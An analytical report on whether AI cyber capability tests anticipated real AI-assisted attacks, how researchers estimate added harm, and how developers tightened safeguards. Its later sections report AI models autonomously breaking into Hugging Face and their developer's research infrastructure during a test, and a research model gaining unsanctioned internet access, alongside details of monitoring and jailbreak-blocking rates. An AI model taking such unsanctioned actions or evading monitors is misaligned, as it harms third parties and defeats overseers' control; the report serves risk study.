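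However, this is a weak explanation for GTG-1002. According to AISI, a larger budget rarely changed results before November 2025 because most models soon got stuck, and Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. Older models did gain something from larger budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models it compared on AISI's puzzles, including o3 from April 2025, were still improving at 50 million tokens. But it counted a model as improving if its score was rising by as little as one percentage point for each tenfold increase in budget.

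Token budgets matter much more for tests in 2026. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a recent model given 2.5 million tokens could reliably complete tasks that would take a human expert about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it could complete tasks of about four hours. Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. No model completed AISI's 32-step corporate range with a budget below 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on that range and a shorter industrial one did not plateau as budgets grew.

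### Newer models

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing an old test with a newer model. Anthropic writes that the GTG-1002 attack depended on abilities that were absent or much weaker a year earlier, including acting independently and using a wide range of software tools. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from security competitions, Claude's success rate with ten attempts rose from 35.9 percent for Sonnet 3.7 (released February 2025) to 76.5 percent for Sonnet 4.5 (late September 2025).

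This progress helps reconcile the campaign with OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that its models could not yet pose severe cyber risks. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 to 8 months, according to AISI's two estimates. At those rates, that length would have grown by a factor of 1.5 to 2 between April and mid-September.

It doesn't explain why OpenAI still rated GPT-5 below High in August, weeks before Anthropic detected the campaign. Sonnet 4.5 also came out too late for GTG-1002 to have used it in the activity Anthropic first noticed.

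Model progress explains much more about the attacks of 2026. The attack system that Google found on an exposed server ran without human approval, but by the time Google reported it, models had also completed whole attacks on AISI's cyber ranges. Test results and incidents were much more consistent by then, at least on whether models could automate intrusions.

### The view that there was no contradiction

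Some of these explanations may be unnecessary if the campaign never conflicted with the tests. Anthropic confirmed only a few intrusions, and nobody measured how many the same group would have achieved without AI. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* summarizes skeptics' view that the report played down the human role and showed only that AI speeds up attacks, which they say security professionals already knew. A model can do 80 to 90 percent of the work in an operation and still provide only modest uplift if skilled hackers could have done the same work with ordinary tools.

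OpenAI's April statement also concerned severe harm, and nothing in the public record of GTG-1002 comes close to meeting the company's definition of it. Wider crime trends cannot supply the missing comparison either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that incident reports and threat intelligence are rarely enough to attribute a trend to AI with confidence, because other causes could produce the same pattern.

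This view is right that the campaign didn't prove the tests wrong. But without a comparison, the uplift is unknown and could have been large. The small number of intrusions doesn't show that it was small, because a group that used automation to attack many more organizations might well succeed against only a small share of them.

The tests also provided little evidence that uplift was modest. Most measured what a model could do alone rather than how much it helped people. The RAND trial did compare people with and without AI, but its participants used chatbots, so it provides little evidence about what a state group could gain from an agent.

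The campaign may have met OpenAI's High threshold, depending on which part of the definition one applies. It probably didn't meet the example of automating a whole attack, since people still approved the main steps. It comes closer to meeting the criterion that a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. If the group had trouble finding that many skilled hackers, Claude removed a bottleneck; otherwise, the benefit was mainly lower cost.

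A better test would compare what the same kind of attacker can do with and without the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends measuring the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment and required expertise for a particular attacker, and recording which human interventions remain. In an invented example, a team can attack 10 organizations a month without AI and breaks into 3. With AI, it attacks 30 and breaks into 4. The uplift looks large if measured by attacks, which tripled, but modest if measured by successful intrusions, which rose by only a third.

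### The argument that tests exaggerated the risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, of Cisco, had already warned in February 2025 that capability tests were a poor guide to real attacks, but they thought the tests often overstated the risk. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that many researchers treat success on a benchmark as direct evidence of risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda thought this often made the risk look too large because benchmarks leave out whether attackers would adopt the capability and how much damage they could do with it.

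Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example was phishing. The FBI's complaint center saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and models could write convincing fraudulent emails. An industry group recorded a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free internet domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda inferred that writing the emails probably hadn't limited the attackers, so a model that wrote better ones would make little difference.

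Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three chatbots with 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask. The chatbots agreed to answer at least 90 percent of them, but their accuracy ranged from 33 to 55 percent. The researchers judged the risk to be only moderate, because a chatbot sped up familiar work without allowing attackers to operate on a much larger scale. The capability results alone might have seemed more alarming.

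The same reasoning supports a different conclusion about agents. Lukošiūtė and Swanda listed lower costs and the ability to attack many victims at once among the factors that would lead attackers to adopt AI. They cited METR's estimate that AI could do some tasks for about a thirtieth of the cost of human labor, and warned that automating the later stages of a ransomware attack could greatly increase its scale. AI helped GTG-1002 and the extortionist of August 2025 largely by lowering their costs and increasing the scale of their attacks.

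The paper was therefore right about what the tests left out, and its judgment of chatbots was reasonable at the time. But the missing factors don't always reduce risk. They reduced it for phishing emails, where the model removed a minor obstacle, but increased it for agents, which replaced much of the labor in an intrusion.

### Whether trends predicted the campaigns

If capabilities were following a steady trend, the campaigns may have been foreseeable even though individual tests were reassuring. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that the latest models' cyber abilities "should not have come as a surprise". His written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), argues that these abilities continue a long-running trend.

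Meserole's clearest evidence is a forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) used the release dates of earlier models to predict how users would rate later ones, then used those ratings to predict test scores. The paper gives one forecast for a simple scaffold and another for the best scaffolds available. It also includes a forecast for Cybench, which Meserole doesn't mention in this part of his testimony.

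| Test | Forecast for January 2026, simple and best scaffolds | Actual results |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% and 87% | About 80% for leading models in early 2026; 93% for Claude Mythos Preview in April |
| Cybench | 55% and 66% | 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, with ten attempts; every task completed by Mythos Preview in April 2026 |

The software forecast was close, but the cyber forecast was too low. The Sonnet 4.5 result isn't strictly comparable, because the test allowed ten attempts and excluded three of the 40 puzzles. Mythos Preview's perfect score, only three months after the forecast date, is stronger evidence that the forecast was too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the gains from giving models more computing power while they work.

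Meserole also points to the growing number of zero-days that AI systems found between 2024 and 2025. Those figures come from separate projects that differed in effort and targets, so they show progress but can't establish a steady rate.

AISI's data fit the claim less well. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already exceeded AISI's trend when Meserole testified, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. The trend also depends on the token budget used in testing. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A change of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, raising growth over a year from sixfold to seventeenfold. Whether a new model is "on trend" can therefore depend on which trend it is compared with.

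Even an accurate forecast of test scores wouldn't have predicted GTG-1002. AISI estimated that, with its standard budget, Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks with 80 percent reliability only if they took a human expert 16 minutes or less. GTG-1002 could still run an operation lasting several days because it had divided the work into small tasks and people could catch some of the mistakes. Someone who knew the 16-minute figure in advance might have thought such an operation was far out of reach.

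Trends could have supported a looser prediction that attackers would soon automate more of their work. Predicting the actual campaigns would also have required judging who would build the necessary software and whether it would save them enough time or money. The extortion case Anthropic published in August 2025 was better evidence on both points than any test score. In that case, one criminal used a coding agent to attack many organizations in a month, and it was reasonable to expect a well-funded state group to do at least as much.

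On October 3, 2025, Anthropic announced that AI's effect on cybersecurity had reached an "inflection point", citing both test scores and cases of misuse. Anthropic had detected GTG-1002 about two weeks earlier, though it didn't tell the public about the group until six weeks after the announcement, so the announcement can't count as a prediction of the campaign.

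## Combining test results and incident data in one risk estimate

Test scores alone would not have predicted GTG-1002, and reports of the campaign can't show how much harm the model added. Several research groups have therefore tried to combine the two kinds of evidence. They have used incidents to decide what to test, used both kinds of evidence to calculate expected harm, and worked out how each new finding should change the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. This work is at an early stage, and the researchers who have calculated risk figures advise against basing decisions on those figures yet.

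### Using incidents to choose the tests

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence group had catalogued. The attempts involved groups from more than 20 countries and ranged from looking up known flaws to automating the theft of email.

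The researchers derived seven attack patterns from this record and from files on conventional break-ins. The patterns were phishing, malware, zero-day attacks, denial of service (flooding a service until it fails), interception of communications, and two common attacks on websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The researchers favored patterns that were frequent, severe, and likely to become easier with AI.

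*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) identifies bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that take the most time, effort or skill. It uses detailed timelines of past attacks and expert estimates of the relative resources each stage requires. A stage counts as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources. AI assistance can save attackers the most at these stages. A model that halves the effort for a stage taking 40 percent of the total reduces the whole attack's effort by a fifth, while automating a stage that takes 2 percent saves at most 2 percent.

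For the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues selected 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, now Irregular. They gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that the AI of the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

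That verdict applies to a model that is now far out of date, but the finding about existing tests is less dated. Those tests mostly covered exploiting software flaws, where the model succeeded only 6 percent of the time. They often gave little coverage to evading detection and attribution, where it succeeded in 40 percent of the challenges. The format may explain part of the difference, since the evasion challenges seemed to need fewer long sequences of exact commands.

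Incident data improved the choice of what to test in this study, but the results were still test scores. The researchers had planned to measure how much a model reduced the cost of each bottleneck and to combine the results into a "cost differential score", but they mainly reported solve rates, along with a chart of where costs might drop. The model solved 30 percent of the malware challenges, which doesn't necessarily mean it makes malware 30 percent cheaper to write.

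Records of past misuse show what attackers tried with older models. At the start of 2025, attackers mostly used AI to save time on separate tasks, so a risk estimate based on those records would have given little weight to software that ran most of an intrusion. Google DeepMind partly accounted for this by giving priority to attacks that better AI might change, and it had identified greater speed and scale as a risk in its own right. But it based its overall verdict on breakthrough capabilities, and a few months later GTG-1002 gained mostly speed and scale from AI.

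### Expert estimates of added harm

Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI have developed the most detailed procedure for estimating expected harm with and without AI. They split the number of attempts in two, so the calculation for one type of attack is

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

Murray and colleagues first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. They estimate the harm from each scenario with little or no AI, using past incidents, threat intelligence and expert review. Next they choose benchmarks to indicate what a model can do. Experts estimate how each factor would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty, giving a range as well as a best guess. Finally, a computer draws random values from those ranges thousands of times and calculates the harm each time,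 producing a spread of possible totals.

Because the link between benchmark scores and harm is set in advance, a developer could in principle enter a new model's results and get an updated estimate without assembling the experts again.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Later papers cite this study under the name of Barrett, another contributor. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They used a Delphi process, in which experts give estimates, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. To produce estimates on a larger scale, the researchers prompted language models to act as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

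The best models of the time increased estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The largest gains tended to be in three stages of an attack: getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

The experts' disagreements may be more informative than these averages. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for the probability of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Even so, better tests alone would leave much of the uncertainty in place, because it concerns quantities that incident data should help to estimate.

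The simulated experts' probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates for quantities were often lower and they expressed less uncertainty. Using them is also circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks they are supposed to measure. Jackson and colleagues discuss this problem in their paper on a workshop of 22 specialists. Agreement with nine human experts on one scenario is only limited reassurance, because nobody knows how accurate the humans were.

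Another difficulty is that models can saturate the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues used Cybench and BountyBench, and Mythos Preview has since saturated Cybench. Their estimates of harm rose significantly at that level, but Cybench scores can't raise them further as models improve. BountyBench still left plenty of room for higher scores in July 2026. An estimate tied to test scores therefore needs new tests and new expert judgments every time a benchmark saturates.

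### A calculation in dollars

Anterola and colleagues used the same general approach in July 2026 to estimate the harm that Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. They divided the $500 billion estimate of annual cybercrime losses among ten types of attack, from mass phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure. For each type, they multiplied the number of extra attempts due to AI by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the loss per success. The table shows their figures for ransomware attacks on large companies and the kinds of evidence that could replace their assumptions.

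| Factor | Value used | Evidence that could inform it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year without AI | 50,000 | Victim surveys, ransomware records, reports from incident responders |
| Extra attempts due to AI | 10%, or 5,000 | Records of misuse, expert estimates |
| Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | 60% | Cyber ranges, expert estimates |
| Loss per success | $4 million | Insurance claims, payment records, studies of breach costs |
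| Added harm per year | $12 billion | Product of the extra attempts, their success rate and the loss |

Across all ten types of attack, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year. To keep it below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what they would have with ordinary public access:

$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 0.015

The result changes in proportion to the estimated total of $500 billion. The permitted exposure would be about 7 percent at the low end of the estimate's range and 0.7 percent at the high end.

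Anterola and colleagues describe the parameter values as their own priors, or starting assumptions, chosen to illustrate the method. The global total comes from outside research, and the 60 percent success rate comes from Mythos Preview completing AISI's corporate range in 6 of 10 runs. The researchers supplied the other values, including how losses divide among the types of attack and how much AI increases the number of attempts.

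With no successes on the range, the estimate would fall from $67.9 billion to $49.9 billion, still about 50 times the $1 billion limit. Nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from the two least sophisticated tiers of attackers, whose attacks include phishing, simple malware and business email fraud. A model could therefore far exceed the limit without being able to complete an intrusion.

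The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed increase in attempts. For phishing, the researchers assume that AI adds 20 percent. With the other values unchanged, the total would fall below $1 billion only if AI added about 0.3 percent to phishing attempts and the increases for other types of attack were reduced in proportion. That seems too small for a model this capable, but there is little evidence for 20 percent either, because reported phishing did not rise noticeably in 2023.

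The 60 percent success rate is also doubtful, because the range had no active defenders. The paper also gives an estimate of 8.4 percent, calculated by multiplying the chances of passing each stage of an attack. Most of those chances come from the SaferAI study of ransomware against smaller companies, so they don't fit this type of attack well. The two estimates are supposed to measure the same thing but differ by a factor of seven. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the gap as an open question and use the higher figure. Using the lower one would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

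The calculation counts only the extra attempts, so it also leaves out any harm from AI helping criminals who would have attacked anyway. In the ransomware example, half of the original 50,000 attempts succeed without AI. If AI raised their success rate to 60 percent too, the added harm would be $32 billion rather than $12 billion. The researchers' general formula allows for this effect, but their dollar figures don't include it.

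On the other hand, the paper assumes that AI gives defenders no help. By its calculation, the total would be $43.1 billion if better defenses prevented half of the added harm from the two lowest tiers. Preventing all of that harm would still leave about $18 billion, most of which depends on the doubtful 60 percent figure.

The conclusion that unrestricted access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm holds under all of these changes. The researchers' estimate that limiting the model to vetted customers would reduce the added harm to $320 million has much weaker support. They assume that such a program excludes almost all low-skilled criminals but admits state hackers much more often, because state hackers can pose as legitimate customers. No measurements support the specific values they chose. The 1.5 percent figure is best used as a target for auditors, who could test how often attackers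 get through identity checks, take over approved accounts or steal the model.

### The proposed minimum threshold

Anterola and colleagues also propose a minimum threshold that would apply to every developer. At its lowest level, the developer would test a model on AISI's 32-step range, setting the number of runs in advance and allowing 100 million tokens for each. The model would need stronger safeguards if the lower end of an exact confidence interval for its rate of completing the range was above zero. The researchers chose this rule so that a single lucky run would not decide the result.

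The rule doesn't achieve that. If a model succeeds once in n runs, the lower end of a 95 percent interval is the success rate p that solves

1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.025

For 10 runs, p is about 0.25 percent, and for 100 runs it is about 0.025 percent. It is above zero for any number of runs, because a model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed. One success is therefore always enough to satisfy the rule.

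One successful run may be a sensible trigger for a capability threshold, but the outcome depends on how many runs the developer chooses. A model with a true success rate of 1 percent would meet the threshold in about 10 percent of ten-run tests and 63 percent of hundred-run tests. Developers that test more thoroughly would therefore be more likely to have to add safeguards. A common floor would need to require the same number of runs from every developer, but the proposal doesn't specify that number.

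A rule that actually guarded against a lucky run would require the lower end of the interval to exceed some positive rate. If that rate were 5 percent, a model would need at least three successes in ten runs. Mythos Preview's first result would have met that standard, but GPT-5.5's two successes would not. Anterola and colleagues considered a positive rate and rejected it because someone would have to defend the chosen rate. That is difficult, but choosing the number of runs involves much the same judgment.

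The floor also doesn't use incident data, and according to the paper, it would stand even if the dollar estimates changed. So although the paper argues for measuring expected harm, its trigger is based on a single capability test. This is probably the more practical choice for now, because an outside auditor can repeat a cyber range test but can't verify how many extra phishing attempts a model will cause.

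### Updating a probability as evidence arrives

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a different way to combine evidence, using Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which arrows between uncertain quantities show which ones influence others. Each quantity has several possible states, each with a probability. When new evidence changes one probability, a computer recalculates the rest. Evidence can come from benchmarks, incident reports, expert opinion or attempts to break a model's safeguards.

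Because data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, the researchers suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. Suppose an expert puts an attack's success rate at 20 percent, with enough confidence to count as 10 cases, 2 of them successful. If investigators then observe 30 real attacks and 12 succeed, the combined estimate is 14 out of 40, or 35 percent. The expert's estimate has less influence as the data accumulate.

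The paper illustrates the idea with a network for phishing, which connects factors such as a model's command of language and the quality of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious message. The paper doesn't calculate the probability that any real model has crossed a threshold, but a simple example with invented numbers shows how such a calculation would work.

*Illustration: one failed test and one incident.* Suppose experts think there is a 30 percent chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The developer has a test that detects 60 percent of models above the threshold and wrongly flags 5 percent of those below it. The test doesn't flag this model. The probability that it has crossed is now

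(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.15

or about 15 percent. Investigators then report an attack that would be five times as likely if the model had crossed the threshold. The odds that it has crossed rise from 0.18 to 0.90, which is a probability of about 47 percent.

The incident raises the probability that the model is dangerous by more than the negative test result lowered it, because the test would miss 40 percent of dangerous models. If the test had flagged the model, the probability would have risen to 84 percent before any incident.

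A period without incidents would change the estimate much less. Suppose an attack like this has a 25 percent chance of being reported within a year if the model has crossed the threshold, and a 5 percent chance if it hasn't. A year with no such report would lower the probability only from 15 percent to about 12 percent.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate and on how strongly the incident indicates a dangerous model. The table shows the results for other values.

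| Starting probability | After the failed test | Incident 2 times as likely | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 9% | 19% | 32% |
| 30% | 15% | 27% | 47% | 64% |
| 50% | 30% | 46% | 68% | 81% |

To choose among the last three columns, investigators would have to judge how easily attackers could have done the same thing with a model below the threshold. For GTG-1002, the ratio might be fairly low because the group had skilled staff and good software, which can make up for a weaker model. The same campaign would be stronger evidence about the model if a lone novice had carried it out with an ordinary coding agent.

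Counting the same evidence twice would also distort the estimate. In the example, treating a news story about the attack as a second incident would raise the probability from 47 to 82 percent with no new information. This is a practical danger with public incident databases. A well-designed network would link every article about an attack to the same event.

The main advantage of a network over a simple chain of multiplications is that it can account for connections between inputs. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so treating the two skills as independent would misestimate the chance of completing an attack. An analyst can also use the network to work backwards from an incident to its likely causes, or vary each input to see which affects the estimate most.

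Bayesian networks require a great deal of information. Analysts need probabilities for 32 combinations if a quantity has five yes-or-no influences, and for 1,024 if it has ten. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, although attackers and defenders constantly react to each other. Analysts can partly get around this by building a new network for each period, but that adds numbers to estimate.

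### The objection that the numbers are falsely precise

Critics of these methods worry that detailed calculations make guesses look like measurements. Some specialists at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted complex models were worth building with such sparse data. Adding detail can make an estimate worse if each new part needs another unsupported number. The number of possible connections between pairs of quantities also grows quickly, from 10 with five quantities to 45 with ten. Most current models avoid this problem by assuming the quantities are independent, which is rarely justified.

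Reporting a range instead of a single figure helps only if the range is realistic. The experts in the SaferAI study differed widely in confidence, and the simulated experts were more confident than the humans, though there was no evidence that they were more accurate.

The lack of outcomes to check an estimate against is harder to fix. The catastrophic attacks that concern AI developers have not happened, so there is no equivalent of the flood records that insurers use to check a flood model. Aviation regulators can require that failures which would prevent safe flight occur less than once per billion flight hours, because aircraft parts fail in well-understood ways. A general-purpose model can fail or help an attacker in ways that nobody has listed.

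Supporters of numerical risk estimates reply that a framework requiring safeguards at "significant" uplift also depends on someone's estimate, which outsiders can't see. Murray and colleagues argue that a number is easier to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses don't change, its builders know they have to revise it. Explicit numbers also show where experts disagree, as with the two estimates of success in Anterola and colleagues' paper.

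This reply is a convincing argument for publishing the calculations, but testing them against real losses is harder than the reply implies. A tenfold increase in global losses would be easy to detect, but an extra $67.9 billion would be well within the uncertainty of the global estimate. Narrower checks are more promising, such as comparing a predicted success rate for novices with the results of a controlled trial, or a predicted rise in ransomware with payment records.

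Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a risk model on past cases by giving it the evidence available before the extortion case or GTG-1002 and seeing whether it would have predicted them. With so few major cases, a good result could easily be luck, especially if the model's builders already knew what had happened. But a model that gave these campaigns almost no chance of happening would be clearly flawed.

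The workshop paper also recommends building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Two risk models might produce different dollar estimates of the damage but identify the same safeguard as preventing the most, and that may be all a developer needs to know. An estimate accurate only to the nearest factor of ten can be useful if it is far from the limit. Such an estimate is much less useful for showing that an AI model is safe, because any set of scenarios may leave out the attack that turns out to matter.

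Agreement between risk models is reassuring only if the models are independent. Anterola and colleagues, for example, find that publishing an AI model's weights is the most dangerous form of release, followed by public access, filtered access, access for vetted customers, and internal use. This order is plausible, but it follows from the level of exposure the researchers assigned to each form of release beforehand, so another team that borrowed those values would get the same ranking.

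## Which evidence moved developers' cyber safeguards

Test results led OpenAI to raise its models' risk ratings, and led both OpenAI and Anthropic to limit who could use their strongest models. Misuse by attackers led Anthropic mainly to improve its detection. The most disruptive change, a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training, followed a third kind of evidence, a break-in that OpenAI's own models committed during a test with no malicious user involved. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appears to have used calculations of expected harm to decide when to strengthen its cyber safeguards.

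| Date | Decision | Evidence behind it | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic responds to GTG-1002 | Misuse | Account bans, better classifiers, work on early detection |
| December 2025 | OpenAI plans as though each new model could reach High | Tests | Advance planning, an advisory council |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | Tests couldn't rule it out | Refusals, classifiers, investigation of abuse |
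| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the cyber category from its policy | None in the public summary | None |
| April 2026 | Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview | Tests | Restricted access |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Breach during a test | Isolation of research systems, wider monitoring |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra | Tests | Encryption, stricter internal controls |
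| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical | Tests | Limited access, stronger refusals, monitoring after release |
| September 20, 2026 | OpenAI pauses training again | A research model got online | Pause until OpenAI had fixed the gap |

### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI began planning for High models in December 2025, citing the jump in its models' capture-the-flag scores that autumn. It also announced an advisory council, starting with cybersecurity, to advise on the boundary between useful capability and potential misuse. Because it expected that attackers might be able to misuse any company's leading models, it was working with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum on a shared understanding of the threats.

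The first model OpenAI treated as High followed in February 2026. As safeguards, OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests and answers), and looks for abuse afterwards in order to stop it. OpenAI reports that it has strengthened these safeguards with each launch since. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity, and it blocked more of the jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) that its automated testing had found.

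In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, not in response to tests or incidents. The document covers cyber offense, but OpenAI continued to base its own decisions on the Preparedness Framework.

On the evening of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and it told the public the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites internal evaluations from the previous few days and the judgment of experts. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also strengthened protection of the model's weights and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling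 risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI was now using tests much more cautiously than in 2025, when falling short on a single test was enough to keep a model below High. It applied controls for a possibly Critical model more than three weeks before it rated Astra Critical.

The September designation was based on further benchmarks and expert-led attacks on hardened software. Neither announcement cites attackers' misuse of AI as evidence for the rating. This omission is reasonable for a capability threshold, especially since attackers had not had access to Astra.

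By the time OpenAI announced the rating, it had decided that its safeguards were good enough for release, and Astra came out two days later. The rating delayed the model and changed who could use all of its abilities. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. More defenders were to get access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned other users that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

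Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each prompt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who tried 12 would have about a 66 percent chance of getting at least one answer. That is a good reason to have the other layers of safeguards, which may catch the attacker during those attempts.

The comparison with Sol may also overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI notes that it designed the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacker model it hadn't used in training.

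### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cyber abilities. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test the full extent of the risk, but nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. Astra was not involved.

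OpenAI first stopped running its leading models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI then moved its research into more isolated environments, one workload at a time. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on August 28.

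The breach also exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company had mainly monitored employees' use of its leading models and its most advanced training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The breach therefore corrected OpenAI's view of the model's capabilities as well as its view of its own security.

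OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

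The cyber thresholds in OpenAI's framework did not require these controls, because only a Critical rating requires safeguards during development. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the models that broke into Hugging Face had a lower rating or none. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it already used in its products would have prevented the breach. If so, OpenAI had adequate safeguards but had not applied them to the systems where it tested its models' most dangerous capabilities.

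OpenAI says the breach led to strict controls on training and evaluation, while the Astra test results led to additional protections for Astra itself. These protections included encrypting saved versions of the model, monitoring all of its tool use, and requiring it to pass alignment tests (tests of whether it behaves as intended) before employees could use it. Fortune (2026) gives the same explanation but attributes it to OpenAI, so it isn't independent confirmation.

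The distinction isn't entirely clear, because OpenAI's August 18 post gives both events as reasons for slowing down, and the events came within weeks of each other. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much OpenAI would have slowed down for either one alone.

### The promised rewrite and a second pause

In the same post, OpenAI promised to change the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and release. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described an unfinished framework, which may not be the revised Preparedness Framework. The September 28 post proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wants this documentation to eventually approach the standard of a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear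 power.

OpenAI's next major system card showed no sign of a new Preparedness Framework and still used the existing categories and levels. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card in November as rating both models Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had changed its practices considerably in the meantime, but apparently had not finished the document that was supposed to define them.

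Those practices appear in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, which describes safeguards for research, internal use and release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and automatically pauses the work if a research model gets online. OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. That time covers only the final shutdown step, so it can't be compared directly with the 30-minute targets for noticing and assessing a problem.

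OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after its expanded monitoring detected that a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July. The company also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI also introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues in mid-September, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). EconoTimes reports that employees can now nominate an incident for public disclosure, and that disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. Better reporting may increase the number of known incidents even if OpenAI's models become safer.

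### What breaches during tests can show

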